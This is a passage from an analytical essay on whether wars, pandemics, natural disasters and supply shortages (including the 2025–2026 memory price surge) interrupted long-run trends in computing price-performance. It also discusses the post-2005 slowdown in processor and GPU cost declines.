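### The Great Depression

The data before 1940 are too thin to show whether the Depression interrupted computing. Nordhaus found almost no growth in those years that it could have interrupted. At Moravec's much faster rate, ten years without progress would have left computing behind the trend by a factor of nearly six. A gap that large might be visible, but Nordhaus found Moravec's figures for these years poorly documented.

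Sales are better recorded for the decade of the First World War. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers produced 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920, more than six times the total for the previous decade. However, a ten-year total can hide a drop in 1917 or 1918, and the series ends before the Depression.

### Why later wars test little

Kurzweil's current chart starts in 1939, so the only world war it covers falls at the very beginning. Since 1945, no war has struck the main centres of computer or chip manufacture. American factories were as safe during the wars in Korea and Vietnam as in peacetime. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, but Intel's major chip plant in Jerusalem kept running.

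A war can test computing's resilience only if it takes away something computing needs, such as factories, engineers, materials or customers. The Korean War instead helped computing by adding to the fear that led to SAGE. The Vietnam War had little visible effect. In Slomovic's figures, government purchases of semiconductors rose by 55 percent between 1964 and 1966, as the United States sent its army into the war, while the whole market grew by 66 percent. Growth continued through both wars, but we can infer little from that about what would happen if a war reached the factories.

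There is a serious argument that war drives computing, because it increases the demand for calculation and rival states cannot risk letting each other get ahead. Armies in the 1940s needed to calculate firing tables and break codes, and later ones needed bomb designs, radar tracking and missile guidance. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency. By 1965 the agency's computing office was spending $15 million a year, about as much as the whole government had spent on computing in 1950. If the argument is right, a future war would cut off some sources of money but open larger ones, and computing's growth would continue or accelerate.

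I find this argument persuasive about money but much less so about production. The German military needed calculation as badly as any other, but bombing still destroyed the Z3. Computing as a whole kept going because American industry was beyond the range of bombers. Rivalry keeps computing advancing if at least one leading producer is out of reach of attack, and in a war over Taiwan there might be no such producer.

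If a war closed commercial markets, governments would also have to replace far more private spending than they did in 1950. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the US federal government paid for nearly two-thirds of the country's research and development early in the Cold War and now pays for less than a fifth, while industry pays for about three-quarters. Governments might well fill the gap, since states at war can raise enormous sums. But a government that lost the world's most advanced chip plants would first have to build new ones, whereas ENIAC's builders could use ordinary radio tubes, which many factories already made. Until the new plants were running, extra money would mostly bid up the price of the remaining chips.

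## Did pandemics, disasters and shortages interrupt it?

No war since 1945 has struck a leading centre of chip production, but floods, earthquakes, a pandemic and material shortages have all disrupted supply. These events are a better test of the smooth trend than the Second World War, because there are monthly price and delivery figures for them.

A shortage can raise the price buyers pay, delay new products, or reduce the amount of computing that manufacturers ship, and any of these can happen without the others. If shops charge three times the list price for a new graphics card, buyers get a third as much computing for their money, but a chart based on list prices will not show the change.

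Price rises are easier to compare when converted into years of lost progress. At Nordhaus's post-war average of 0.45 a year, a doubling in price cancels about a year and a half of progress (ln 2 ÷ 0.45) for as long as the higher price lasts.

### Covid-19 and the chip shortage

Covid-19 is the only pandemic that can test the trend. The record is uninformative about the 1918 influenza, as it is about the First World War. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 fall within the record, but hardly anyone has studied their effect on computing. Even if progress had stopped for a whole year, Nordhaus's growth rate for the surrounding decade would have fallen by only about four percentage points, which is well within his standard errors of about ten points for those decades.

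The clearest sign of the Covid-19 shortage was the wait for chips. The average time between order and delivery, tracked by the financial firm Susquehanna, rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 weeks in May 2022. fDi Intelligence (2022) gives these figures in days, but BNN Bloomberg's *Chip delivery times fall by a day as companies see some relief* gives the same peak in weeks, which must be right. Hamling, Bucaille and Crossan, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, put the wait at 20 to 52 weeks for many types of chip in mid-2021. They expected the shortage to last 24 months, about as long as the one of 2008 and 2009.

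Long waits for chips do not prove that factories were producing less. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported an average wait of 16 weeks early that year, already above the previous peak in 2018, and warned that some buyers might be ordering more than they needed. It is also hard to measure how much waits grew during 2021, because SemiMedia's *Chip lead time extended to 25.8 weeks* (2022) notes that Susquehanna changed its method and revised its earlier estimates.

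Output rose during the shortage. Manufacturers shipped about 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, more than in any earlier year, and PC makers sold nearly 350 million machines, up from about 300 million in 2020. People working and studying at home wanted more computers than the industry could supply. By 2023, PC sales had fallen to about 260 million. A Susquehanna analyst told fDi Intelligence that waits for chips shortened in late 2022 mainly because demand fell. By late 2022 there was a glut of chips for consumer electronics, but electric car makers still wanted more.

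The pandemic therefore increased the amount of computing shipped, at least at first. People probably made some of the extra purchases a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have, which would help explain the slump that followed.

Official price indexes rose surprisingly little. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the price of imported chips fell by about 2.2 percent a year between July 2012 and November 2020, then rose by 11 percent in 20 months. The 8.2 percent increase over the year to June 2022 was the largest since 1993, when an explosion wrecked a Japanese plant that made much of the world's resin for chip packages.

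The FRED Blog (2021) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis suggests that chip prices may have risen so little partly because large buyers had long-term contracts. It notes that producer prices for intermediate goods as a whole had risen by over 21 percent in a year, while chip prices stayed fairly stable. If contracts held prices down, the shortage affected customers mainly through longer waits.

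The official indexes were slow to recover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Semiconductor Price Indexes* (2024) shows import prices peaking in July 2022 at 8.2 percent above their December 2020 level. At the end of 2023 they were still 3.4 percent above it. At their old rate of decline they would have been 6 percent below it, so they were about 10 percent above their old path, a gap equal to only 11 weeks of progress at Nordhaus's rate. Prices charged by American chipmakers took longer to come down. By November 2025 they were back just below their October 2021 level, according to YCharts' *US Producer Price Index*.

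These indexes are weak evidence about price-performance, because official indexes capture much less of the improvement in computing than Nordhaus's does. But they show that contract buyers paid very different prices from those in shops.

Graphics cards were the extreme case. In May 2021, German shops charged 318 percent of list price for Nvidia's cards and 216 percent for those of its rival AMD, according to figures from the German technology site 3DCenter, reported in Windows Central's *AMD Radeon and NVIDIA RTX GPU prices have almost returned to normal* (2022). For Nvidia buyers, the markup cancelled about 2.6 years of progress in performance for the price.

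The surcharge on graphics cards rose from about 55 percent in July 2021 to over 80 percent in December, according to HWCooling's *GPUs finally getting cheaper, Radeon prices are lowest in a year*. By April 2022 it had fallen to 19 percent for Nvidia's cards and 12 percent for AMD's. Nvidia's remaining surcharge was equivalent to losing less than five months of progress.

The pandemic only partly caused these prices. People also bought graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, and HotHardware's *Radeon Graphics Card Prices Plunge Below MSRP Amid Crypto Crash* describes a correlation between card prices and the cryptocurrency market. AMD's cards fell below list price when that market crashed.

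New products still mostly arrived on time. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production with its 5-nanometre process (a new way of making smaller transistors) in the first half of 2020, and Apple sold devices with the new chips that autumn. TSMC's 3-nanometre process was due to enter mass production in the second half of 2022 and did so in the last days of that year. Nvidia released new families of consumer graphics cards in the autumns of 2018, 2020 and 2022. The most prominent delay was at Intel, which announced in July 2020 that chips made with its next process would be about six months late. Intel blamed a manufacturing defect, and its previous process had already been years late before the pandemic.

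Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699, the same list price as the RTX 2080 it replaced, and reviewers found it roughly two-thirds faster. A chart based on list prices would therefore show steady progress, but someone who paid the average Nvidia surcharge of May 2021 got only about half as much performance per dollar as the RTX 2080 had offered at list price.

Computing technology kept to its smooth trend through Covid-19, but many buyers temporarily paid more than that trend implied. For graphics cards, most of the excess had disappeared within a year of the peak.

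### Earthquakes, floods and neon

Earlier disasters usually disrupted the supply of one component or material at a time. The effects depended on how much of it customers had in stock and how quickly other manufacturers could make it.

The earthquake that struck Taiwan in September 1999 cut power to the chip plants at Hsinchu, then as now one of the industry's main centres. Memory prices on the open market, which had already been rising, jumped again. Most plants were close to normal production within a few weeks. An interruption this short does not show up in Nordhaus's rates, which are averages over about a decade.

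The March 2011 earthquake in Japan did more lasting damage. It stopped plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. It also badly damaged a factory owned by Renesas, a major supplier of chips for cars. Renesas restarted production there in June and regained its earlier output by autumn. World chip sales in 2011 were about the same as in 2010.

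The floods in Thailand later that year interrupted the supply of hard drives more severely. Thailand made around 40 percent of the world's hard drives, and water filled the factories of Western Digital, one of the two largest makers. Worldwide shipments fell by about 30 percent in the last quarter of 2011. Retail prices of many drives at least doubled within weeks and took about two years to return to their earlier levels.

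Storage had been getting cheaper every year before the floods, so a buyer who paid the pre-flood price two years later had lost two years of progress. It is hard to say how much of that loss the floods caused, because mergers also left less competition to push prices down. Seagate completed its purchase of Samsung's disk business in December 2011, and Western Digital completed its purchase of Hitachi's the following March. The floods hardly affected calculations per second, so a chart of processors could stay smooth while the cost of storage jumped.

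The war in Ukraine threatened the supply of neon, which chipmakers use in small quantities. Some of the lasers that print circuits onto wafers need very pure neon, and two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's supply. Both stopped production within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold, but chipmakers had stocks, and some had found other suppliers or begun to recycle the gas after an earlier price rise in 2014. No major chipmaker had to stop production for lack of neon.

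Neon could still have added to costs. Import prices for chips rose by 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2022, the largest three-month rise in almost 29 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the pandemic shortage peaked in the same months, and these figures don't separate its effect from the war's.

### Helium, energy and shipping in 2026

The Iran war of 2026 has disrupted the supply of another gas, helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and machinery and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. They have no good substitute. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex on 28 February, and the state energy company halted production two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The Strait of Hormuz was also effectively closed to Western shipping. The world lost about 30 percent of its helium supply as a result,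 and prices rose by 40 to 100 percent.

Qatar said the attacks had cut its yearly helium exports by 14 percent and that repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half its usual monthly amount. But many chipmakers had long-term contracts and did not feel the shortage immediately.

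Taiwan was unusually exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Taiwanese buyers had evidently not diversified their suppliers of other gases after the neon scare of 2022. According to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, China then restricted helium exports on 10 July to protect its own supply, a sign that it expected the shortage to continue.

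But buyers found replacements. By mid-July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Shipments of memory chips, most of which come from South Korean companies, were still growing in the third quarter. The helium shortage has therefore raised costs without visibly stopping chip production, though some plants may have lost output and growth might have been faster without the war.

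The war has also made fuel and transport more expensive. Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) reports that war had disrupted global oil supplies, and cites an investor who said freight costs in the autumn were 25 percent higher than a year earlier. These costs affect chipmakers and their customers, but are small compared with the rise in the price of memory.

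American import prices reflect all these pressures. The index for computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose from 55 in June 2026 to 61.1 in October, according to FRED's *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* (2026). The index excludes tariffs. In *Second Wave of Inflation*, Richter (2026) calculates a rise of 26.9 percent over the year, using an estimated starting value because a government shutdown left no figure for October 2025. He attributes most of the reversal to spending on AI data centres. TTNews (2026) likewise links the 3.6 percent rise in May, at the time the second-largest monthly rise since 1994, to the rush into AI.

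### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

A boom in demand caused the largest price shock. It affects both DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. In October 2025, a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 DRAM chip cost $8.70 under contracts between manufacturers and large customers. By September 2026 it cost $48, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The price rose 5.5-fold in 11 months, whereas memory normally gets cheaper every year.

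Sales figures confirm that the rise went far beyond one type of chip. The market researcher TrendForce put global DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025). A year later it was 4.7 times as much, at $192.6 billion (UDN, *北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026). Counterpoint, a rival research firm, found almost the same increase.

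Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices. DRAM shipments grew by only about 4 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to ITHome's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). NAND flash shipments rose 14 percent over the year while revenue rose nearly 400 percent, according to Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*. The average price of NAND flash therefore more than quadrupled.

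AI data centres are the main cause of the memory shortage. In late 2025, American cloud companies began ordering memory early to secure supplies. Manufacturers then shifted production towards memory for servers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). That left less for phones and PCs. TrendForce reported that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 percent in the following quarter.

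Demand later spread to ordinary memory in data centres. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely more on general-purpose processors than earlier AI services did. ITHome cites Counterpoint's estimate that the number of graphics processors per general-purpose processor in data centres had fallen from four to two. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

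The shortage has hurt buyers of consumer devices most. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent. But the rapid growth in AI computing capacity that Epoch AI measured happened during the same shortage.

High memory prices could eventually slow AI as well. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total spending would rise by another 50 percent. That would leave about 9 percent less in 2027 for everything else, including processors and buildings (1.5 × 32 ÷ 53 = 0.91). The forecast may prove too high, but if it is right, the companies could buy fewer new processors despite record spending.

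Producers expect supplies to remain tight for years. Counterpoint does not expect major new DRAM plants to open before 2028. It expects most new NAND capacity in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*. Customers are acting on similar expectations. Eight have committed at least $93.9 billion for about two-thirds of SanDisk's shipments in its 2028 financial year.

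Near-term forecasts have been less consistent. In October, industry sources said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. The two forecasts cannot both be right about the whole market, and TrendForce's fits third-quarter growth better.

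TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly, but not to fall. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its forecast for 2027 as rises of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Together these would add another 8 to 31 percent over the year. Some prices have started to fall on the open market, where buyers pay that day's price. One common chip of the older DDR4 type fell about 7 percent in three weeks of November 2026, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026). The price of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was still rising, at $60.83.

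### How far memory prices have left their trend

Farmer and Lafond provide a way to judge the size of this shock. For DRAM, they estimate a drift of −0.45 a year in the logarithm of cost, with yearly noise of 0.38. In a normal year, then, the price falls by about 36 percent. Suppose that it doubles instead:

- change in the logarithm: ln 2 = 0.69
- distance from the expected change: 0.69 + 0.45 = 1.14
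- distance in standard deviations: 1.14 ÷ 0.38 = 3.0
- progress undone if the loss is never made up: 1.14 ÷ 0.45 = 2.5 years

The table applies the same calculation to two measures of the actual shortage. For the DDR5 chip, it scales the expected fall and the noise to 11 months. For DRAM as a whole, it uses TrendForce's revenue figures and assumes that shipments grew by a quarter over the year. Shipments probably grew more slowly than that, which would make the implied price rise larger.

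| | Price doubles in a year | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | All DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price multiplied by | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Distance from the expected change | 1.14 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| Standard deviations | 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Years of progress undone if permanent | 2.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

If yearly shocks followed a normal distribution, one of 4.6 standard deviations would occur about once in half a million years. It is more likely that the normal distribution badly underestimates how often large shocks to memory prices occur. The single-chip figure is also somewhat exaggerated, because it compares two selected months, while the noise estimate comes from yearly data.

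The number of years lost also depends on the trend. If memory progress had already slowed to half its long-run rate before the shortage, the rise in the DDR5 price would undo about 8.5 years of progress instead of 4.7, because lost progress would take twice as long to regain.

If the price follows a random walk with drift, the loss would last. The price would start falling again from its new level and take 3.8 years to get back to $8.70, in the middle of 2030. To return to the old trend by the end of 2028, the price would have to fall by 96 percent from its September level, to about $2.

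At least part of the loss will probably reverse, because manufacturers still know how to make memory and much of the price increase has gone into profits. Samsung alone reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. Profits this large give manufacturers a strong reason to build new plants, and more supply should eventually push prices back towards costs. Prices also fell after the previous boom. Server memory cost about $1 per gigabit at its peak in 2018, and DRAM later fell to 20 to 30 cents, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same products.

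The effect on computing as a whole is smaller than the effect on memory. If memory makes up 47 percent of the cloud companies' spending after a four- or fivefold price rise, they are paying 54 to 60 percent more for the same equipment than they would at the old prices. That increase cancels about one year of progress at Nordhaus's rate for a data centre, compared with four or five years for memory alone.

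### The events compared

In the last column, "old path" means the path each measure would have followed without the event. A price that normally falls has to drop below its earlier level to return to that path.

| Event | Measure | Size | Duration | Return to the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Chip production at Hsinchu | Power cut stopped the plants | Days to weeks | Within weeks |
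| Japan earthquake, 2011 | Supply of silicon wafers | About a quarter of world supply stopped | Months | Within the year |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Price of hard drives | At least doubled for many models | About two years | Uncertain, because company mergers followed |
| Covid-19 | Average wait for chips | From 13.6 to 27.1 weeks | Over two years | Still 25.5 weeks in October 2022 |
| Covid-19 | US import prices for chips | Up 8 to 11 percent, depending on the index | At least three years | Still about 10 percent above it at the end of 2023 |
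| Covid-19 and cryptocurrency | Street price of Nvidia graphics cards | 3.2 times list price | Over a year | Within 19 percent of list price by April 2022 |
| Covid-19 | New processes and processors | No clear delay | None | Stayed close to it |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | Supply of neon for chipmaking | About half of world supply stopped | Months | Chip production continued |
| Iran war, 2026 | Supply of helium | About 30 percent of world supply lost | Repairs may take five years | Not yet, but memory shipments kept growing |
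| AI demand, 2025–2026 | Contract price of a DDR5 chip | 5.5 times higher in 11 months | Producers expect tight supply into 2028 | Not yet |

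## Has the trend slowed without any war or pandemic?

The price of general-purpose computing has fallen much more slowly since about 2005, when engineers could no longer make transistors smaller and faster without also making chips hotter. This limit has set ordinary processors back further than any war, flood or pandemic is known to have done. AI chips have stayed closer to the old pace, partly because they do simpler arithmetic.

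### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

A transistor uses energy each time it switches. The power it draws is roughly:

- power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70 percent. The transistor covers half the area, C and V both fall to 70 percent, and f can rise by 40 percent. Each transistor then uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors fit in the same space, so a chip of the same size uses about the same total power and gets no hotter, even though it runs 40 percent faster.

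Better designs that used the extra transistors brought a second gain of about 41 percent per generation, so performance doubled with each generation, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022). Processors became 1,000 times as fast in the 20 years before 2005.

All this depended on lowering the supply voltage. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises steeply as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. By the early 2000s, leakage wasted so much power that they could not lower that voltage much further. Horowitz (2014) found that chips running at peak performance seemed to stay at a supply voltage of 0.9 to 1.1 volts. With the supply voltage fixed, a smaller transistor that switches 40 percent faster draws as much power as the old one. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore draws twice the power,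 or 40 percent more if the clock speed stays the same.

Transistors have also been shrinking more slowly. Zhang puts the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years, up from two in the 1970s. He proposes a curve of gradually slowing growth, in which the logarithm of density is proportional to t ÷ ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. But this curve slows too little to match those doubling times. If its doubling time was two years in 1975, it would have been only 2.3 years in 2022.

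### Many cores, graphics processors and AI chips

Designers responded first by putting several cores on each chip, which helps only with work that programs can divide. If a fraction p of a job can run on n cores at once, Amdahl's law gives the gain:

- speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

If 95 percent of a job can be split among cores, eight cores finish it 5.9 times as fast as one, and 64 cores only 15 times as fast. Cores also share the chip's power supply. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that chips with many cores would reach a power limit of their own within a few years, and suggested circuits designed for particular applications or algorithms.

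Graphics processors (GPUs) were already close to this idea. They apply one instruction to many numbers at once, so they spend less of their power on fetching and scheduling instructions. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do almost only matrix multiplication. The first version performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use the same approach.

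Some of the gain came from building bigger chips and supplying them with more power. Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. The 2025 model needs two to three times as much power as the best general-purpose processors and costs almost five times as much. Chip size has nearly stopped growing, because the machines that print circuits can't expose more than 858 square millimetres at once, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, released from 2024, join two chips to get around this limit.

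### The energy record

The end of constant-power shrinking shows clearly in data on computing's energy efficiency. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years for more than six decades. Jonathan Koomey later re-examined the data with Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, and they reported in a 2016 Electronic Design article that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. By 2016 a kilowatt-hour could power about 70 times as much computing as in 2000, compared with nearly 1,200 times as much if the old rate had continued.

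Both rates are for computers running at full output, but most computers seldom run that way. Naffziger and Koomey therefore also estimated efficiency in typical use, where a machine can save most of its energy by switching to a low-power mode between tasks. For AMD's notebook processors, typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. For servers between 2009 and 2016, it doubled every 1.7 years in typical use but only every 2.9 years at full output. Once an idle machine uses almost no energy, further savings have to come from active computing. Naffziger and Koomey expected laptops to reach that point in the 2020s.

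Whether the trend has slowed for AI chips depends on the precision of the calculations. Epoch AI (2023) found that the efficiency of chips doing ordinary 32-bit calculations doubled every three years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a doubling time of two years for the leading chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues report 1.57 years for Nvidia's best GPUs at 16 bits, the same as Koomey and colleagues found for the twentieth century.

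### What a dollar buys on an ordinary processor

Coyle and Hampton matched processors' SPEC scores with their prices for 2000 to 2022. They concluded that the fall in the cost of computing first slowed in the mid-2010s, but their own price series also shows an earlier slowdown. The paper prints its rates as base-10 logarithms in percentage form, so an entry of 19.5 percent a year means that cost fell by 36 percent a year. The table converts these rates into doubling times for computing per dollar.

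| Period | Processors | GPUs | Both, if GPU use grew fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.3 years |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |

Coyle and Hampton's summary fits the number of tasks that processors could finish in a given time, but not the cost of computing, which fell less than half as fast after 2005. Adding GPUs removes most of the second slowdown but not the first, and it requires a guess about how much computing GPUs did. The last column assumes that their share of computing was 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 30 percent a year. If it grew by only 10 percent a year, the final doubling time would be 16 years.

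The rate for 2000 to 2005 matches Nordhaus's post-war average. If it had continued, a dollar spent on processors in 2022 would have bought about 2,000 times as much computing as in 2005, but it bought about ten times as much. The gap equals nearly 12 years of progress, compared with about four years for the slow decade after 1975 and 2.6 years for the worst markups on graphics cards during Covid-19. Costs rose after 2015 on one of the four SPEC measures, but excluding that measure shortens the gap by less than a year.

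Coyle and Hampton say the chip shortage may have made the slowdown worse but did not start it. Their sample leans towards powerful servers, and some of their prices come from volunteers' websites, so the 21-year figure is much less certain than the slowdown itself.

Other data from before the pandemic support them. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017), Grace used GPU specifications and a public collection of processor tests. She found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years but was now taking about twelve, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 3.6 years. She called the result tentative because her sources often contradicted each other. AI Impacts' full investigation, *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), points out that a tenfold error in the data is tolerable when measuring the trend over a century, but not over the last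 five years.

### The effect of shorter numbers

A number's precision is how many binary digits, or bits, a chip uses to store it. Scientists often need 64 bits, graphics normally uses 32, and neural networks can work with 16, 8 or sometimes 4. Halving the bits halves the memory each number takes up and usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second.

Epoch AI (2023) studied 47 AI chips and found that speed doubled every 2.3 years for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same pace for 16-bit arithmetic. Using tensor cores and shorter numbers made a chip 5 to 18 times faster on average, depending on the format. At a doubling every 2.3 years, that gain equals five to ten years of progress, though Epoch AI puts it at three to nine. On Nvidia's H100, 8-bit whole-number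 arithmetic is about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which equals 11 years of progress at the same pace. Shorter numbers account for only part of this gain, since Nvidia also devoted more of the chip to these formats.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. The kind of arithmetic measured changes within both series. Nvidia had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips, then switches to true 16-bit arithmetic and, from 2017, to tensor cores. The 32-bit series switches in 2020 to a tensor-core format that, according to Epoch AI, has only 19 bits.

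Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that tensor cores belong in the trend because they are now the main source of a GPU's speed. Including them is right for measuring what an AI developer can get from a chip, but Epoch AI's fixed-precision rate is better for measuring how quickly engineers improve a given operation. Over 18 years, doubling every 1.43 years multiplies speed by about 6,000, while doubling every 2.3 years multiplies it by about 230. On this rough comparison, tensor cores and shorter numbers account for the 27-fold difference.

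The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs, which matters for some scientific work, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen because Nvidia gave the chip space to AI arithmetic. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits, so physicists who need that precision can still buy fast hardware from AMD.

### Fast and slow growth from the same years

Even with precision fixed, the measured growth rate depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month. Epoch AI suspects that growth looks faster for the AI group because researchers moved to better GPUs over time, which would speed up the measured trend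 even if the hardware on sale did not change.

Prices add further variation. Del Sozzo and colleagues used release prices, which rose by 14.8 percent a year across Nvidia's data-centre range and by 22.7 percent for the best GPU of each year. 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but because prices rose, speed per dollar doubled only about every two years. Release prices also miss later discounts. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* notes that GPUs often get cheaper after release and that some popular models are old. During shortages, street prices can rise far above list prices, as in 2021.

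When a chip had no clear release price, Epoch AI (2023) estimated one from Google's rental rates, assuming that Google kept 40 percent as profit. Rental prices reflect competition between cloud companies as well as improvements in chips. In Britain, Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's rental prices, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market.

The newest estimate, also from Epoch AI, uses the prices buyers actually paid between 2023 and 2025, weights each chip by how much they spent on it, and adjusts for inflation. It also multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. On this measure, the computing a dollar bought grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated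 on 5 November, still gives this as the current rate, but the data end before most of the 2026 rise in memory prices.

The 49 percent rate comes from a line fitted through 12 quarters, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Growth can therefore nearly stall for a year and a half simply because the next generation of chips has not arrived.

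American export controls had a small effect. To comply with them, Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20, which provided about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Without the H20, average computing per dollar in the second quarter of 2024 would have been about 8 percent higher.

Epoch AI's figures also favour Google and Amazon, because Epoch AI prices their in-house chips at roughly what the two companies pay manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, but an outside customer would have had to pay Google's profit margin too.

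| Source | Chips | What it counts | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | Processors, 2005–2015 | SPEC test scores | 3.4 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | Best GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations, later on tensor cores | 2.5 years |
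| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations, later on tensor cores | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs with few 64-bit units | 64-bit operations | 14 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | Operations multiplied by bits | 1.7 years |

None of these matches "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which holds that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, or double in speed every 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the figure is so high because it compares 16-bit arithmetic at the start of the period with 4-bit arithmetic at the end.

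### The argument that the long curve still holds

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the LessWrong post that described a consistent trend from 1900 to 2023, argues that doubling-time estimates of two to three years miss the larger pattern because they cover only one technology, the GPU, as its growth levels off. Using Kurzweil's upward-bending chart, the post fits a curve on which the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023 and would keep shrinking. If a new technology takes over, as others did before, computing in 2030 could be about 1,000 times cheaper than in 2023, compared with about ten times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth.

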